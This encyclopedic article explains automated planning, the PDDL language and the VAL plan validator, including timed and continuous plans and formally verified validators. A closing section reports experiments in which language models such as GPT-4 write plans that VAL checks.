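# Plan validation and execution monitoring in automated planning and robotics

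## What planners, validators and execution monitors do

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the planner, searches for a plan, a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. Nau and Ghallab, in *Measuring the Performance of Automated Planning Systems*, mention applications as different as controlling a spacecraft and playing a bridge hand. Much of the field's notation goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Nilsson and Fikes of the Stanford Research Institute described in *STRIPS* (1970).

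A planner usually works with other programs. A plan validator may check the finished plan before execution starts. An executive turns the plan into commands, and an execution monitor compares what then happens with what the plan needs or predicts. If the two differ, a program or a person has to make a new plan. Engineers often build these as separate programs, which makes it tempting to divide responsibility so that one program proposes what to do and the others deal with the results. How far that division can go depends on what each program computes, which is easiest to see in the simplest kind of planning.

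### The classical model

Researchers call the simplest kind classical planning. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) lists five parts: a finite set of states, one initial state, a set of goal states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that maps a state and an action to exactly one next state. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016), in *Automated Planning and Acting*, write the function as γ and let it be partial. Action a is applicable in state s if and only if γ(s, a) has a value, and that value is the predicted outcome. A plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ solves the problem if γ(s₀, a₁) = s₁, γ(s₁, a₂) = s₂, and so on, ending in a goal state sₙ.

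On this definition planning is a search for a path through a graph, and one might wonder what is left to research. The trouble is the size of the graph. Even very simple problems, as Nau and Ghallab point out, can have far more states than the universe has particles, so nobody can write the graph down. Planners instead store a state as a set of facts and compute the next states as they need them. For each action a the modeller supplies the facts that must hold beforehand (the preconditions), the facts that the action makes false, Del(a), and the facts that it makes true, Add(a). If the preconditions hold in s, the new state is

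s′ = (s − Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

or in words, the old state minus the deleted facts, plus the added facts. This is the STRIPS update, though STRIPS itself was more ambitious: Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, let a state be any collection of formulas in first-order logic and gave the program a theorem prover to work with them. The order of the two operations matters a little. Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, delete first and add afterwards, so a fact that an action both deletes and adds comes out true.

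The formula carries over unchanged any fact that is on neither list. If the modeller leaves out one of an action's effects, the computed state therefore lacks that effect, and no later step of the calculation corrects the omission.

### A robot fetches a box

A robot in room 1 must bring back a box from room 2. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) describes a similar three-action task that ends with the robot back where it started, still holding the container. In the example used here, the goal is for the box to be in room 1, so the robot must also put it down.

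Three kinds of action are enough. Moving takes the robot from one room to the other. Picking up requires the robot and the box to be in the same room and the gripper to be empty. Putting down requires the robot to be holding the box. Modellers usually write such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott released in 1998. In PDDL the pick-up action might look like this:

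```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b - box ?r - room)
  :precondition (and (robot-in ?r) (box-in ?b ?r) (gripper-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (box-in ?b ?r))
               (not (gripper-empty))))
```

The planner replaces each word that begins with a question mark with a particular box or room. The facts marked "not" in the effect form the delete list, and the rest form the add list. A complete PDDL task has a domain description and a problem description. The domain description defines the object types, the predicates (kinds of fact, such as box-in) and the actions. The problem description lists the objects and initial facts and states the goal. One domain can be used for any number of problems. McDermott's maxim for the language was "physics, not advice", which Fox and Long take to mean that a PDDL file should describe how the world behaves and leave out hints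 on how to search.

The plan for the box has four actions, and the update gives the state after each.

| Action | Deleted facts | Added facts | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | robot in room 1, box in room 2, gripper empty |
| 1. Move to room 2 | robot in room 1 | robot in room 2 | robot in room 2, box in room 2, gripper empty |
| 2. Pick up the box | box in room 2, gripper empty | holding the box | robot in room 2, holding the box |
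| 3. Move to room 1 | robot in room 2 | robot in room 1 | robot in room 1, holding the box |
| 4. Put down the box | holding the box | box in room 1, gripper empty | robot in room 1, box in room 1, gripper empty |

In the model, the box is in no room after action 2. This modelling choice is convenient because the definition of the move action then doesn't have to include the box, even when the robot is carrying it. The six facts in the table could combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only six make sense, because the robot must be in one of two rooms and the box must be in one of two rooms or in the gripper. The update formula doesn't rule out the other 58, such as a robot in both rooms at once, but a well-written set of actions never leads to them from a sensible starting state. In a slightly larger example by Ghallab and colleagues, with two robots, three loading docks and three containers, about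 a billion combinations of values are possible and fewer than 750 of them are real states.

### Searching forward means predicting

Most planners relevant here search forward. Such a planner keeps a list of partial plans, each paired with the state it leads to, and starts with the empty plan and the initial state. At each step, it takes a pair off the list and returns the plan if the state satisfies the goal. Otherwise, it applies the update once for every applicable action, discards any state already visited, and adds each remaining state to the list with the longer plan that reaches it.

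The search is short for the box problem. At the start, the robot can only move to room 2. There it can pick up the box or go back, but going back leads to a state already visited, so the planner drops that branch. With the box in its gripper, the robot can put it down again (already visited) or carry it to room 1. In room 1, it can return to room 2 with the box (already visited) or put the box down, which reaches the goal. The planner has computed seven outcomes to find a plan of four actions. On bigger problems, the discarded predictions can far outnumber the useful ones, so planners use heuristics, which are quickly computed estimates of the distance to the goal, to steer the search towards promising states.

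A planner is sound if it produces only valid plans and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 2025). A plan is valid if, according to the action model, each action is applicable in the state where it is executed and the final state satisfies the goal. Forward search is sound, barring bugs, because it adds only applicable actions and returns a plan only when it reaches a state that satisfies the goal. Whether it is complete depends on the search strategy. Breadth-first search, which tries all shorter plans before longer ones, always terminates on a classical problem and returns a plan if there is one. Hill climbing takes the action with the best estimate at each step and never backtracks, so it can fail to find a plan for a solvable problem.

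A classical planner has therefore predicted the effects of every action in its plan before any validator starts work. The validator takes the same initial state, action descriptions and formula, and recomputes the four states in the table. This repetition is useful because a planner is a complicated program with many shortcuts for pruning and estimating, any of which may contain a mistake. Simulating a given plan takes little code and one update per action, whereas planning in the worst case takes time exponential in the size of the problem description. Independent code that repeats the calculation, such as VAL, the validator of the planning competitions, can catch a programming error in the planner but not an error in the action model, because both programs read the same file.

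A validator reports whether a plan is executable and whether it is valid, two properties that Fox and Long define separately. A plan is executable if each action is applicable when its turn comes. It is valid if it is executable and ends in a state that satisfies the goal. Removing the first move from the box plan makes it non-executable, because the robot cannot pick up a box in room 2 while it is in room 1. Removing only the last action leaves the plan executable but not valid, because the robot returns to room 1 with the box still in its gripper.

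The validator's role changes when the program that proposes the plan does not compute the effects of actions. Such a generator might string actions together because they often followed one another in old plans. The present-day case is a language model, which *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024) treats as a black box with no explicit search process. The model may work out intermediate states, but it is not guaranteed to. The validator therefore makes the first dependable prediction of what the plan will do, whereas a classical planner would already have made one. Discarding every plan that fails validation makes the generator and validator sound as a pair, even though the generator alone is not. It does not make them complete, because the generator may still never propose a valid plan when one exists.

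### Four jobs and their inputs

It helps to separate the jobs by what goes into each, whatever programs happen to do them.

| Job | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | action model, initial state, goal | a plan |
| Validating before execution | action model, initial state, goal, finished plan | a verdict, and the action where the plan fails |
| Monitoring during execution | plan, the facts it needs or predicts, observations | a discrepancy, or none |
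| Replanning | action model, current state, goal | a new plan |

Plan repair, which changes part of the old plan instead of starting afresh, needs the old plan as a further input.

Planners and validators work entirely from descriptions. Only execution monitors use observations, and even these may be unreliable. Ghallab and colleagues use different symbols for predicted and observed states, and they stress that the observed state is the state of the robot's knowledge, parts of which may be out of date. If the robot's camera last viewed room 2 ten minutes ago, "box in room 2" was true then but may not be true now.

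The jobs combine in several ways. The same book gives three procedures for acting with a planner. In the first, the robot makes a new plan before every action and performs only the plan's first step. This suits an unpredictable environment but delays every action if planning is slow. In the second, called lazy, the robot keeps its plan as long as a simulation of the remaining actions from the latest observed state succeeds. The third runs planning and acting side by side and always takes the next action from the newest plan.

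The lazy procedure bears on the question of separation because its monitor is in effect a validator that runs repeatedly, each time from a new initial state. Suppose somebody hands the robot a parcel just before it sets off for the box. The move to room 2 is still applicable, so a monitor that checks only the next action lets the robot walk to room 2 before detecting that the gripper is full. A monitor that simulates the whole remaining plan detects the failed precondition of the pick-up before the robot moves, but it needs the action model to predict the state in which the pick-up will take place.

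Ghallab and colleagues concede that it is sometimes hard to tell that a plan needs replacing without making a new one, and that the lazy procedure may then not detect a problem until it is no longer easy to fix.

### Checking the plan and checking the model

A validator checks whether a plan fits a model, but its result doesn't show whether the model fits the world. Ghallab and colleagues describe a perfect fit as one where each action in the model corresponds to an activity in the environment, and whenever the action is applicable in a state, performing the activity in the corresponding situation produces the situation that corresponds to the predicted state. They regard this as an ideal and say that a planning domain is necessarily an imperfect approximation, which trades accuracy against computing time and how easily users can understand it.

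In their example of a fetching errand, execution can depart from the ideal in many ways. The door may be locked, somebody may put another object on the robot in the hallway, a navigation error may take the robot to the wrong room, or the object it was sent to fetch may not be where people normally keep it. If any of these happened in the box problem, the plan would fail, but the validator would still report it as valid because the PDDL files would not have changed.

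Finding such errors requires comparing the files with the actual rooms, doors and boxes. Engineers can do part of this in advance by testing. An execution monitor does another part as the plan runs, one state at a time, but it can report a wrong prediction only after the action has gone wrong. That is good enough when a robot has walked into the wrong room and can walk back, but not when an action leads to a dead end, a state from which the robot can no longer reach the goal. Ghallab and colleagues therefore want a complete plan before acting when actions are costly, risky or irreversible. They note that designers in such applications often have to engineer the surroundings so that little happens that the model does not cover.

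Neither kind of checking makes up for what a goal leaves out. Classical goals describe only the final state, which Nau and Ghallab list as a separate restriction because such goals can't specify states to avoid along the way. The box goal requires only that a box be in room 1. If the box had been propping open a fire door, moving it would let the door fall shut. This would be a side effect, a change that the goal neither requires nor forbids. The validator would still pass the plan, and so would a monitor whose list of facts doesn't include the door.

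### What each job assumes

Nau and Ghallab list eight restrictive assumptions behind classical planning. Some are for convenience, such as the assumption that actions take no time. The ones that matter most for dividing work among planners, validators and execution monitors are a known initial state, deterministic actions and no outside events, along with the closed-world assumption, which is built into the usual way of writing states.

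Generating and validating a plan both depend on a known initial state, because both calculations start from it. If every action has exactly one outcome, they need no further observations, because the initial state determines all the later ones, and the executive can run the plan "open-loop", that is, without feedback. Monitoring doesn't require a known initial state, and may reveal that the assumed one was wrong. Replanning assumes that the current state is known. A robot that arrives in room 2 and finds no box has detected that its old description was wrong, but has no correct one to plan from. The work-around in Ghallab and colleagues' book is to guess another location, enter the guess as a fact, and call the planner again.

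Plan generation and validation also assume determinism. A monitor still works when that assumption fails, and would have little to do if actions always succeeded, but it checks execution against the single predicted state. Replanning is more awkward because it responds to a failed action, yet a classical planner makes the new plan assuming that the same action will now succeed.

Plan generation and validation also assume that only the robot's own actions change the world, and monitoring is meant to detect when this assumption fails. Replanning relies on a weaker version of the assumption. The new plan starts from a state the robot observed before the planner began computing, so the relevant parts of the world must not change until the planner finishes.

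The closed-world assumption is the rule that any fact not listed as true is false. In a sample problem by Fox and Long, a truck in Rome must reach Paris on half a tank, which is enough for one drive. The problem file lists a direct road from Rome to Paris and a route through Berlin. Deleting the line for the direct road would make the goal unreachable, because the planner would treat that road as absent rather than unknown, and the route through Berlin takes two drives. Roads in the file also run one way unless the modeller lists the return direction separately.

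Generating and validating rely on this rule whenever they test a condition. Monitoring and replanning also depend on it, though less obviously. A monitor can correct the truth value of a fact that the model contains, such as changing "box in room 2" from true to false. But if a cat is asleep in the box and the model has no predicate for it, no observation will produce a discrepancy about the cat. The replanner then starts from a state description with no cat in it. An open world, a setting with objects, facts or events that the action model lacks, therefore affects all four jobs, while an unreliable gripper or an interfering passer-by mostly affects generating and validating, which come before execution.

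Nau and Ghallab say that classical planning excludes most problems of practical interest. Later, Ghallab, Nau and colleagues took a milder view, saying that a classical model's errors may be acceptable if they are rare and their consequences mild, and that richer models are much harder to build and to reason with. The two judgements are compatible. Much of the practical case for classical planning rests on the hope that validation and execution monitoring will deal with the model's errors. That hope is reasonable when the task is to fetch a box from the next room. Whether it is reasonable for a spacecraft, a file system or a car in traffic is an empirical matter, so the question for each case is whether one component can propose plans while another takes care of their consequences.

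## The VAL validator and the planning competitions

Fox and Long, who ran the third International Planning Competition in 2002, had about 5,000 plans to judge and called automation essential. There were too many plans to simulate by hand, and an answer key would not have helped because a planning problem usually has many valid plans. They used VAL, a program that a group at Durham and later Strathclyde developed and kept extending as PDDL grew.

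McDermott had already written a simple validator for PDDL, but it accepted only plans in which one action follows another. The 2002 competition used PDDL2.1, which extended the language with numbers and time. Actions could now overlap, and two actions that were harmless in sequence could interfere with each other when they ran at the same time.

Competitors also used VAL to check their planners' output while debugging. PDDL2.1 has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each construct means, but Howey, Long and Fox (2004) remark in *VAL* that few people read such definitions in detail and even fewer understand all of them. Running a small plan through the validator is easier. A shared validator also addresses the problem that two teams may interpret the language differently, since a proof that a planner is sound holds only for its developers' interpretation.

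### From three files to a verdict

VAL takes a domain file, a problem file and a plan. For a classical plan the procedure is short:

1. Parse the files, and check that every action in the plan exists in the domain and has objects of the right types.
2. Start from the initial state.
3. Take the next action and test its precondition in the current state. If the precondition is false, the plan fails here.
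4. Otherwise, apply the STRIPS update and return to step 3.
5. After the last action, test the goal.

Unlike a planner's search, this loop never involves a choice.

In *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, Howey, Long and Fox (2005) explain that VAL, without options, reports only that a plan has failed. A verbose option names the failing action, but this may not help much if the action has a long precondition, so they added advice. VAL works out the advice by going through the parts of the precondition. If a fact should be true and is false, the advice is to make it true. If several conditions must all hold, the advice covers each one that doesn't, and if any one of several would do, the advice is to satisfy at least one. For the box plan without its first move, the advice would be to make "robot in room 2" true before the pick-up. Similar reports are now also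 sent to language models that write plans, for instance in *SCOPE* (2026).

The advice doesn't include an action that would make the fact true. In the worst case, finding one is as hard as the original planning problem, so Howey and colleagues automated only the easy cases. They were working on operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose landing failed in December 2003. In their example, the lander was to photograph a rock called "peanuts" and then examine it with a microscope. VAL found that nothing in the plan focused the microscope or brought it to the rock. Only one action could focus it, so the repair software inserted that action, along with a movement of the arm. The inserted action had an unmet precondition of its own. The software was designed to leave this for the next round so that the human planner could accept, change or reject each repair.

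### Timed plans

A timed plan gives each action a starting time and, in square brackets, a duration. In PDDL2.1, the modeller attaches each condition of such an action to its start ("at start"), its end ("at end") or the time in between ("over all"). "Over all" excludes both end points, so in an example by Fox and Long, a truck must stay where it is throughout the loading but may drive off at the instant the loading finishes. To require the truck to be there at that instant too, the modeller must add an "at end" condition.

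To validate a timed plan, Fox and Long split every action into instantaneous actions. One represents the start and another the end, each with its own conditions and effects. A third kind has the "over all" conditions as its precondition and no effects. They insert a copy of it midway between each pair of successive times at which anything in the plan starts or ends while the original action is running. The loop for classical plans then works almost unchanged. One check per gap is enough as long as nothing changes within the gap.

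When two actions occur at the same instant, VAL tests both preconditions against the state just before and then applies both sets of effects. The outcome must not depend on their order, so Fox and Long's "no moving targets" rule forbids an action from changing a fact or number that another action reads at that instant. The rule sometimes forbids pairs that look harmless. Suppose action A requires P, deletes it and adds Q, while action B requires "P or Q". B's condition is true before and after A, but VAL rejects the pair because neither P nor Q has a reliable value at the moment of change. A more permissive rule would also take more computation to check, since a validator would have to consider every order in which the actions might interleave. Other researchers, including McDermott, let simultaneous actions take effect one after the other. Howey and Long (2003), in *Validating plans with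 continuous effects*, object that it is unclear how anyone executing the plan could guarantee the order.

Conflicting actions therefore need a gap between them. In theory any gap above zero is enough, but a program must use a specific number. Conditions raise a similar difficulty, because a plan may require an action at time √2 while a plan file can hold only a decimal such as 1.41. VAL tests numerical conditions to within a tolerance and uses the same figure as the minimum gap. Fox and Long reason that an executive that measures values only that finely can't be expected to time its actions any more finely.

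PDDL2.1 also requires a timed plan to include the end of every action it starts. If a robot strikes a match for light, the match going out could still interfere with another part of the plan, even after the robot no longer needs the light. Sapa, a planner of the time, could violate this rule by stopping as soon as the goals held, with such effects still to come.

### Charge that changes between actions

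One check per gap is no longer enough when a number changes continuously. Take a rover that drives for 10 time units, starting with 15 units of charge and using 2 per time unit. Its drive action might look like this in PDDL2.1:

```
(:durative-action drive
  :parameters (?r - rover)
  :duration (= ?duration 10)
  :condition (over all (>= (charge ?r) 0))
  :effect (decrease (charge ?r) (* #t 2)))
```

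The symbol #t stands for the time since the action began, so the effect sets a rate of change. A second action charges the battery at 1 unit per time unit and continues until after the drive has ended. Measure time t from the start of the drive, and let charging begin at time s. VAL adds up the rates that apply in each gap, which here are −2 before s and −1 after it:

charge(t) = 15 − 2t, up to time s

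charge(t) = 15 − s − t, from time s to time 10

| Time | Charge if charging starts at 5 | Charge if charging starts at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 |

If charging starts at time 5, the battery reaches exactly 0 as the drive ends, and the condition "at least 0" holds. If charging starts at time 6, the charge reaches 0 at time 9 and the condition fails after that. The charge changes linearly within each of the two pieces, so VAL can reject the second plan by checking only the values at the ends of each piece. Its advice for such a failure includes the part of the interval in which the condition holds, here everything up to time 9.

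The 2002 competition left out continuous effects because planners could not yet handle them. Modellers usually substitute a single deduction, here of 20 units, and its timing affects which plans pass. If the deduction comes at the end of the drive and the "over all" condition is unchanged, the plan that starts charging at time 6 now passes. The modelled charge rises from 15 to 19 during the drive and drops to −1 at time 10, when the "over all" condition no longer applies. The modeller can prevent this by requiring at least 20 units just before the deduction.

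That condition still doesn't catch a violation in the middle of the drive. If the charger instead adds 5 units per time unit starting at time 8, the model has 15 + 10 = 25 units just before the deduction, which is enough, and 5 afterwards. In the continuous version, the battery is empty at time 7.5, is at −1 at time 8 and doesn't get back to zero until about 8.33. The rover would have stopped before the charger came on, but the validator checks only the values 25 and 5, which are both acceptable.

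For simplified models, Fox and Long recommend deducting energy at the start and crediting new charge only when charging ends, so that no plan can spend energy it doesn't yet have. But this can rule out valid plans. The rover has 15 units and the deduction is 20, so VAL would also reject the valid plan that starts charging at time 5.

Curved lines bring a further difficulty. Howey and Long describe a generator with a 60-unit fuel tank that burns 1 unit per time unit. A spare tank with 25 units drains into it over 25 time units, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. If refuelling starts when the generator has 55 units left, its level t time units later is

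55 + t − 0.04t²

This gives 55 at both the start and the end, which is within the limit, but 61.25 halfway through, when the tank has overflowed. To catch such cases, VAL looks for roots, the times at which a quantity crosses its limit. In April 2003 it could guarantee a verdict only for linear effects, or for polynomial effects whose "over all" conditions were at most quadratic, according to Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*. By December it had a method that finds every root of any polynomial in an interval. It needs them all because missing one can lead to a wrong verdict. Many systems of differential equations have no infallible method of solution, so VAL limits what it accepts and identifies plans that it cannot check correctly.

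### Events that are not in the plan

PDDL2.1 lets only the plan's actions change the world, apart from changes that come simply with the passage of time, such as sunrise. PDDL+ extends it with processes and events that occur by themselves when their conditions hold, such as a bath overflowing once the water reaches the rim. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events*, extended VAL to simulate them. An event fires when its condition becomes true and can fire again only after the condition has been false. Plans don't list events, so VAL has to look for them after every change. An explosion that requires a gas leak in a kitchen and a lit match has 1,810 possible versions in a world of 5 kitchens and 362 matches, although VAL can limit its search to those that involve something that has just changed.

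Some PDDL+ plans have no clear end. If each impact of a bouncing ball is an event and each bounce is smaller than the last, infinitely many impacts can fit into a finite time. Howey and colleagues decided such cases weren't worth handling, and they warn that VAL may fail unpredictably on them or never terminate. It is also debatable when to test the goal, since an event after the last action can undo what the plan achieved. VAL tests the goal after the last such event.

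PPS, a newer simulator, avoids much of the mathematics by moving in fixed time steps. Scala, Percassi and Vallati (2026) present it in *PPS* as a way to fill a shortage of PDDL+ tools. It computes the state at multiples of a step, which is 1.0 unless the user chooses another value. It stops at the first inapplicable action, lists the unmet goals and estimates how far away they are. It can also print the whole state at every step, which helps users find mistakes in a model. But an event whose condition is true only between two steps never fires in the simulation. This is a milder form of the weakness in the end-of-drive deduction, and the user can reduce it by choosing a smaller step.

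### The cost of checking and the cost of finding

In propositional planning, which leaves out numbers and time, VAL updates the state once per action, so its running time is polynomial in the combined size of the problem and the plan. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

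The comparison depends on counting the plan as part of the input. Checking is fast relative to the length of the plan, but not always relative to the size of the problem. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, for example, is a small planning problem whose shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a validator has to simulate every one.

Numeric expressions widen the gap in difficulty between planning and validation. Fox and Long cite a proof by the planning researcher Malte Helmert that planning with PDDL2.1's numeric expressions is undecidable, meaning that no program can tell in every case whether a plan exists. Validation remains decidable as long as continuous change is simple enough, because the plan already fixes every action, time and duration. In the generator problem, a planner that is to empty the whole first tank as early as possible must work out that it has to wait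 until the generator has run for 6.25 time units. VAL only has to check that the time given in the plan works.

Simulation alone can't validate a plan in hierarchical planning. The planner starts with a task, such as delivering a parcel, and uses methods supplied by the modeller to break it into smaller tasks and finally into actions. A sequence of actions is a solution only if these methods could have produced it. A validator that receives only the actions must reconstruct the breakdown, which is an NP-complete problem and so has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Checking is easy again if the planner also supplies the breakdown it used.

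VAL can confirm that a plan works, but not that it is optimal, because that would require showing that no better plan exists. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) uses VAL to grade language models' plans during training. For tasks that require the best plan, it also uses a reference value from the planner Fast Downward, so anyone relying on the result has to trust that planner.

A planner that claims a problem is unsolvable has no plan to simulate, but it can supply a certificate, a proof that a simple program can check. Abdulaziz and Lammich's *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* cites certificates that Eriksson, Röger and Helmert proposed in 2017. The basic kind describes a set of states that includes the initial state, contains no goal state and has no action leading out of it. Suppose the box domain had no put-down action. The set of all states in which the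 box is not in room 1 would then be a certificate. It includes the initial state and excludes the goal, and neither moving the robot nor picking up the box makes "box in room 1" true, so no plan can leave the set. A proof of optimality can take the same form, as a certificate that no plan exists within a smaller budget. For some problems, the description of the set may be far larger than the problem itself.

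### Who checks the validator?

VAL is written in C++, with many optimisations that make it fast but also make its code hard to compare with the definition of PDDL. In 2018, Abdulaziz and Lammich tested it alongside INVAL and a validator of their own. They found that VAL could confuse two facts if their object names were identical when joined together. For example, if an action required predicate P of the objects OA and OB, VAL would accept P of O and AOB instead. They used this error to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan containing an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 competition instances. INVAL, which Patrik Haslum wrote in Common Lisp to stay close to the definition of PDDL, was much slower. With its type-checker switched on, it could also run forever if a domain's types had circular dependencies.

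These errors probably did little harm to the competitions. On competition problems, the validators disagreed mostly because of the crashes. The wrong verdicts appeared only on other examples, so testing on the competition problems would not have revealed them. Abdulaziz and Lammich take this as an argument for proof over testing.

Their own validator comes with such a proof. They defined the meaning of a fragment of PDDL in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 224 in VAL's code. They also wrote an efficient checker and proved that it accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid under that definition. Someone deciding whether to trust the checker can therefore read the definition and ignore the optimised code. The proof doesn't cover the parser, though, so a misread file could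 still produce a wrong verdict. The checker's speed was comparable to VAL's on most domains.

No proof can show that the definition matches what PDDL's users have in mind, and PDDL is ambiguous in places. For example, it lets a modeller declare a type as a subtype of "either" of two others, and validators differ on what this means. Abdulaziz and Lammich left that feature out. To guard against mistakes in the rest of the definition, they proved some properties that any sensible definition should have, such as that a correctly typed plan never leads to an ill-formed state.

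In *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) present a formally verified validator for timed plans. It uses exact fractions instead of a tolerance and accepts any gap between conflicting actions, however small, whereas VAL can reject a valid plan if the user sets the tolerance too high. They ran both programs on plans that two planners produced for problems from the 2014 competition, and the verdicts always agreed. The verified program was always slower but never took more than a second.

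That agreement is good evidence for VAL on the kind of timed plan that planners actually produce. It doesn't extend to the battery example, because the verified validator doesn't support numeric quantities other than time. PPS handles numbers but has no proof of correctness, and it shares a code library with the planner ENHSP. Scala and colleagues consider this an advantage because the library is well tested. However, if ENHSP produced the plan, an error in the shared code could affect both the plan and the verdict.

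### What "valid" leaves open

If the validator is correct, a "valid" verdict means that the plan, carried out exactly as written, reaches the goal in the world the files describe.

Real executives don't keep to the schedule exactly. The rover that starts charging at time 5 ends its drive with a charge of 0, but if it starts charging a hundredth of a time unit late, it ends at −0.01. One of Howey and Long's generator plans begins the second refuelling at time 85.99, just before the generator would run dry at 86. They note that the plan is valid but not robust, and would prefer to refuel well away from the limit. A stricter definition of validity could require every slightly mistimed version of a plan to be valid too. Fox and Long found that checking this would be intractable, so the executive and its monitor still have to handle small deviations.

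The files may also describe the wrong problem. This is a practical concern when a language model writes them, since a plan can be valid for a misstated problem. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) therefore reports how often a generated file passes a series of tests, including VAL, separately from how often it matches the reference problem. Human planners have a related difficulty with goals that they can't write down. Howey and colleagues mention goals in space operations that are political, ambiguous or secret. VAL can check whether a plan for such goals is executable, but people have to judge whether it does what they wanted.

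## Language models whose plans are checked by a validator

A language model is a program that has learned, from large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it is given. When a language model writes a plan and the validator VAL checks it, VAL simulates the actions, but the model may not have done so. The pair is therefore the clearest test of whether one program can propose plans while another checks what they would do.

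### Failures on PlanBench

In 2022, most claims that language models could plan were based on everyday tasks, where planning is hard to distinguish from recall of the training text. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) instead uses two domains from planning competitions: Blocksworld, in which a robot arm restacks blocks, and Logistics, in which vehicles deliver packages. Templates turn each PDDL problem into English, and a parser turns the model's answer back into actions for a plan validator. The eight kinds of test include finding a plan, finding an optimal plan, judging a given plan and replanning after an unexpected change.

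In one example, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on top of a red one. The reference plan had four actions. GPT-4's plan had six because it first moved the red block unnecessarily, but the plan was valid, so it counted as a success.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that, on average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems, but only 26 of 600 when the actions and objects had misleading names. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, so they suspected that the models were retrieving plans they partly remembered. They thought the models had plenty of knowledge about actions and typical recipes but could not combine it into plans whose steps didn't interfere with each other. Consistent with this, GPT-4's plans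 improved when the researchers relaxed the domains to remove interference between actions.

### Generate, test and feed back

A model that often fails at the first attempt may still succeed at a later one. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, gave GPT-4 up to 15 attempts at each problem:

1. A program turns the domain and problem files into an English prompt and adds one solved example.
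2. The language model writes a plan.
3. A parser extracts the actions.
4. VAL simulates them. If the plan is valid, the loop ends.
5. Otherwise, a new prompt gives the first inapplicable action and its unmet preconditions or, if the plan is executable, the unmet goals.
6. The model writes another plan, and the loop returns to step 3.

Like VAL's advice, this feedback does not include the missing action. The model might work out the action and add it, or it might rewrite the whole plan and make a new mistake later in the plan.

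In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4 also checked its own plans, replacing VAL. On 100 Blocksworld problems, GPT-4 solved 40 at the first attempt, 55 with its own criticism and 88 with VAL's. The self-critique runs ended with 45 invalid plans, 38 of which GPT-4 had approved. Many researchers had expected self-critique to work because checking a plan is computationally easier than finding one. Kambhampati's group was sceptical because that argument applies to programs that run a checking algorithm, and a model that recalls likely text may not be running one.

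Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, added three more domains: the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24; graph colouring, in which no two connected points may have the same colour; and Blocksworld with disguised names. In the table, a sound checker is a program that accepts only correct answers. For the planning problems, this program is VAL.

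| Domain (100 problems each) | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker, first error fed back | Sound checker, same prompt up to 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique worsened results in three of the four domains. In graph colouring and disguised Blocksworld, this was mainly because GPT-4 rejected nearly every answer, including 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid plans, so the loop continued after finding a correct answer and ended with an incorrect one.

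In plain Blocksworld the trouble was wrong approvals. When Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on single plans, it approved 64 of 345 invalid ones, or 19%, which looks much better than 38 of 45. But a loop gives bad plans many chances. If the errors were independent, the probability that at least one of 15 invalid plans would get through is

1 − (281/345)¹⁵ ≈ 0.95

A checker that is right four times out of five is therefore of little use in a loop that stops at the first approval. VAL doesn't have this problem because it never approves an invalid plan, however many the model submits, barring bugs in VAL itself.

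The last column of the table shows how much of the improvement came from more attempts alone. VAL's explanations helped in Blocksworld, but for graph colouring, a pass-or-fail verdict followed by a new attempt from scratch worked about as well as an explanation. The benefit of more attempts is also limited. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance of solving each Blocksworld problem, 15 independent attempts would solve more than 99.9% of them, but it solved only 68%. The failures must be concentrated in problems that GPT-4 hardly ever solves.

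Kambhampati and colleagues generalised the loop into a design they call LLM-Modulo, which replaces the single validator with several critics that each check one aspect of the plan. The language model proposes candidate plans and may also convert them into the format a critic needs, or help a user fill in an incomplete request. As with a single validator, the combination is sound but not necessarily complete. It can accept a plan that violates a requirement no critic checks.

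### 360 new tasks

The scores above are GPT-4's, and later models do far better. Corrêa and colleagues tested several generations on 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps, whereas PlanBench's have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan.

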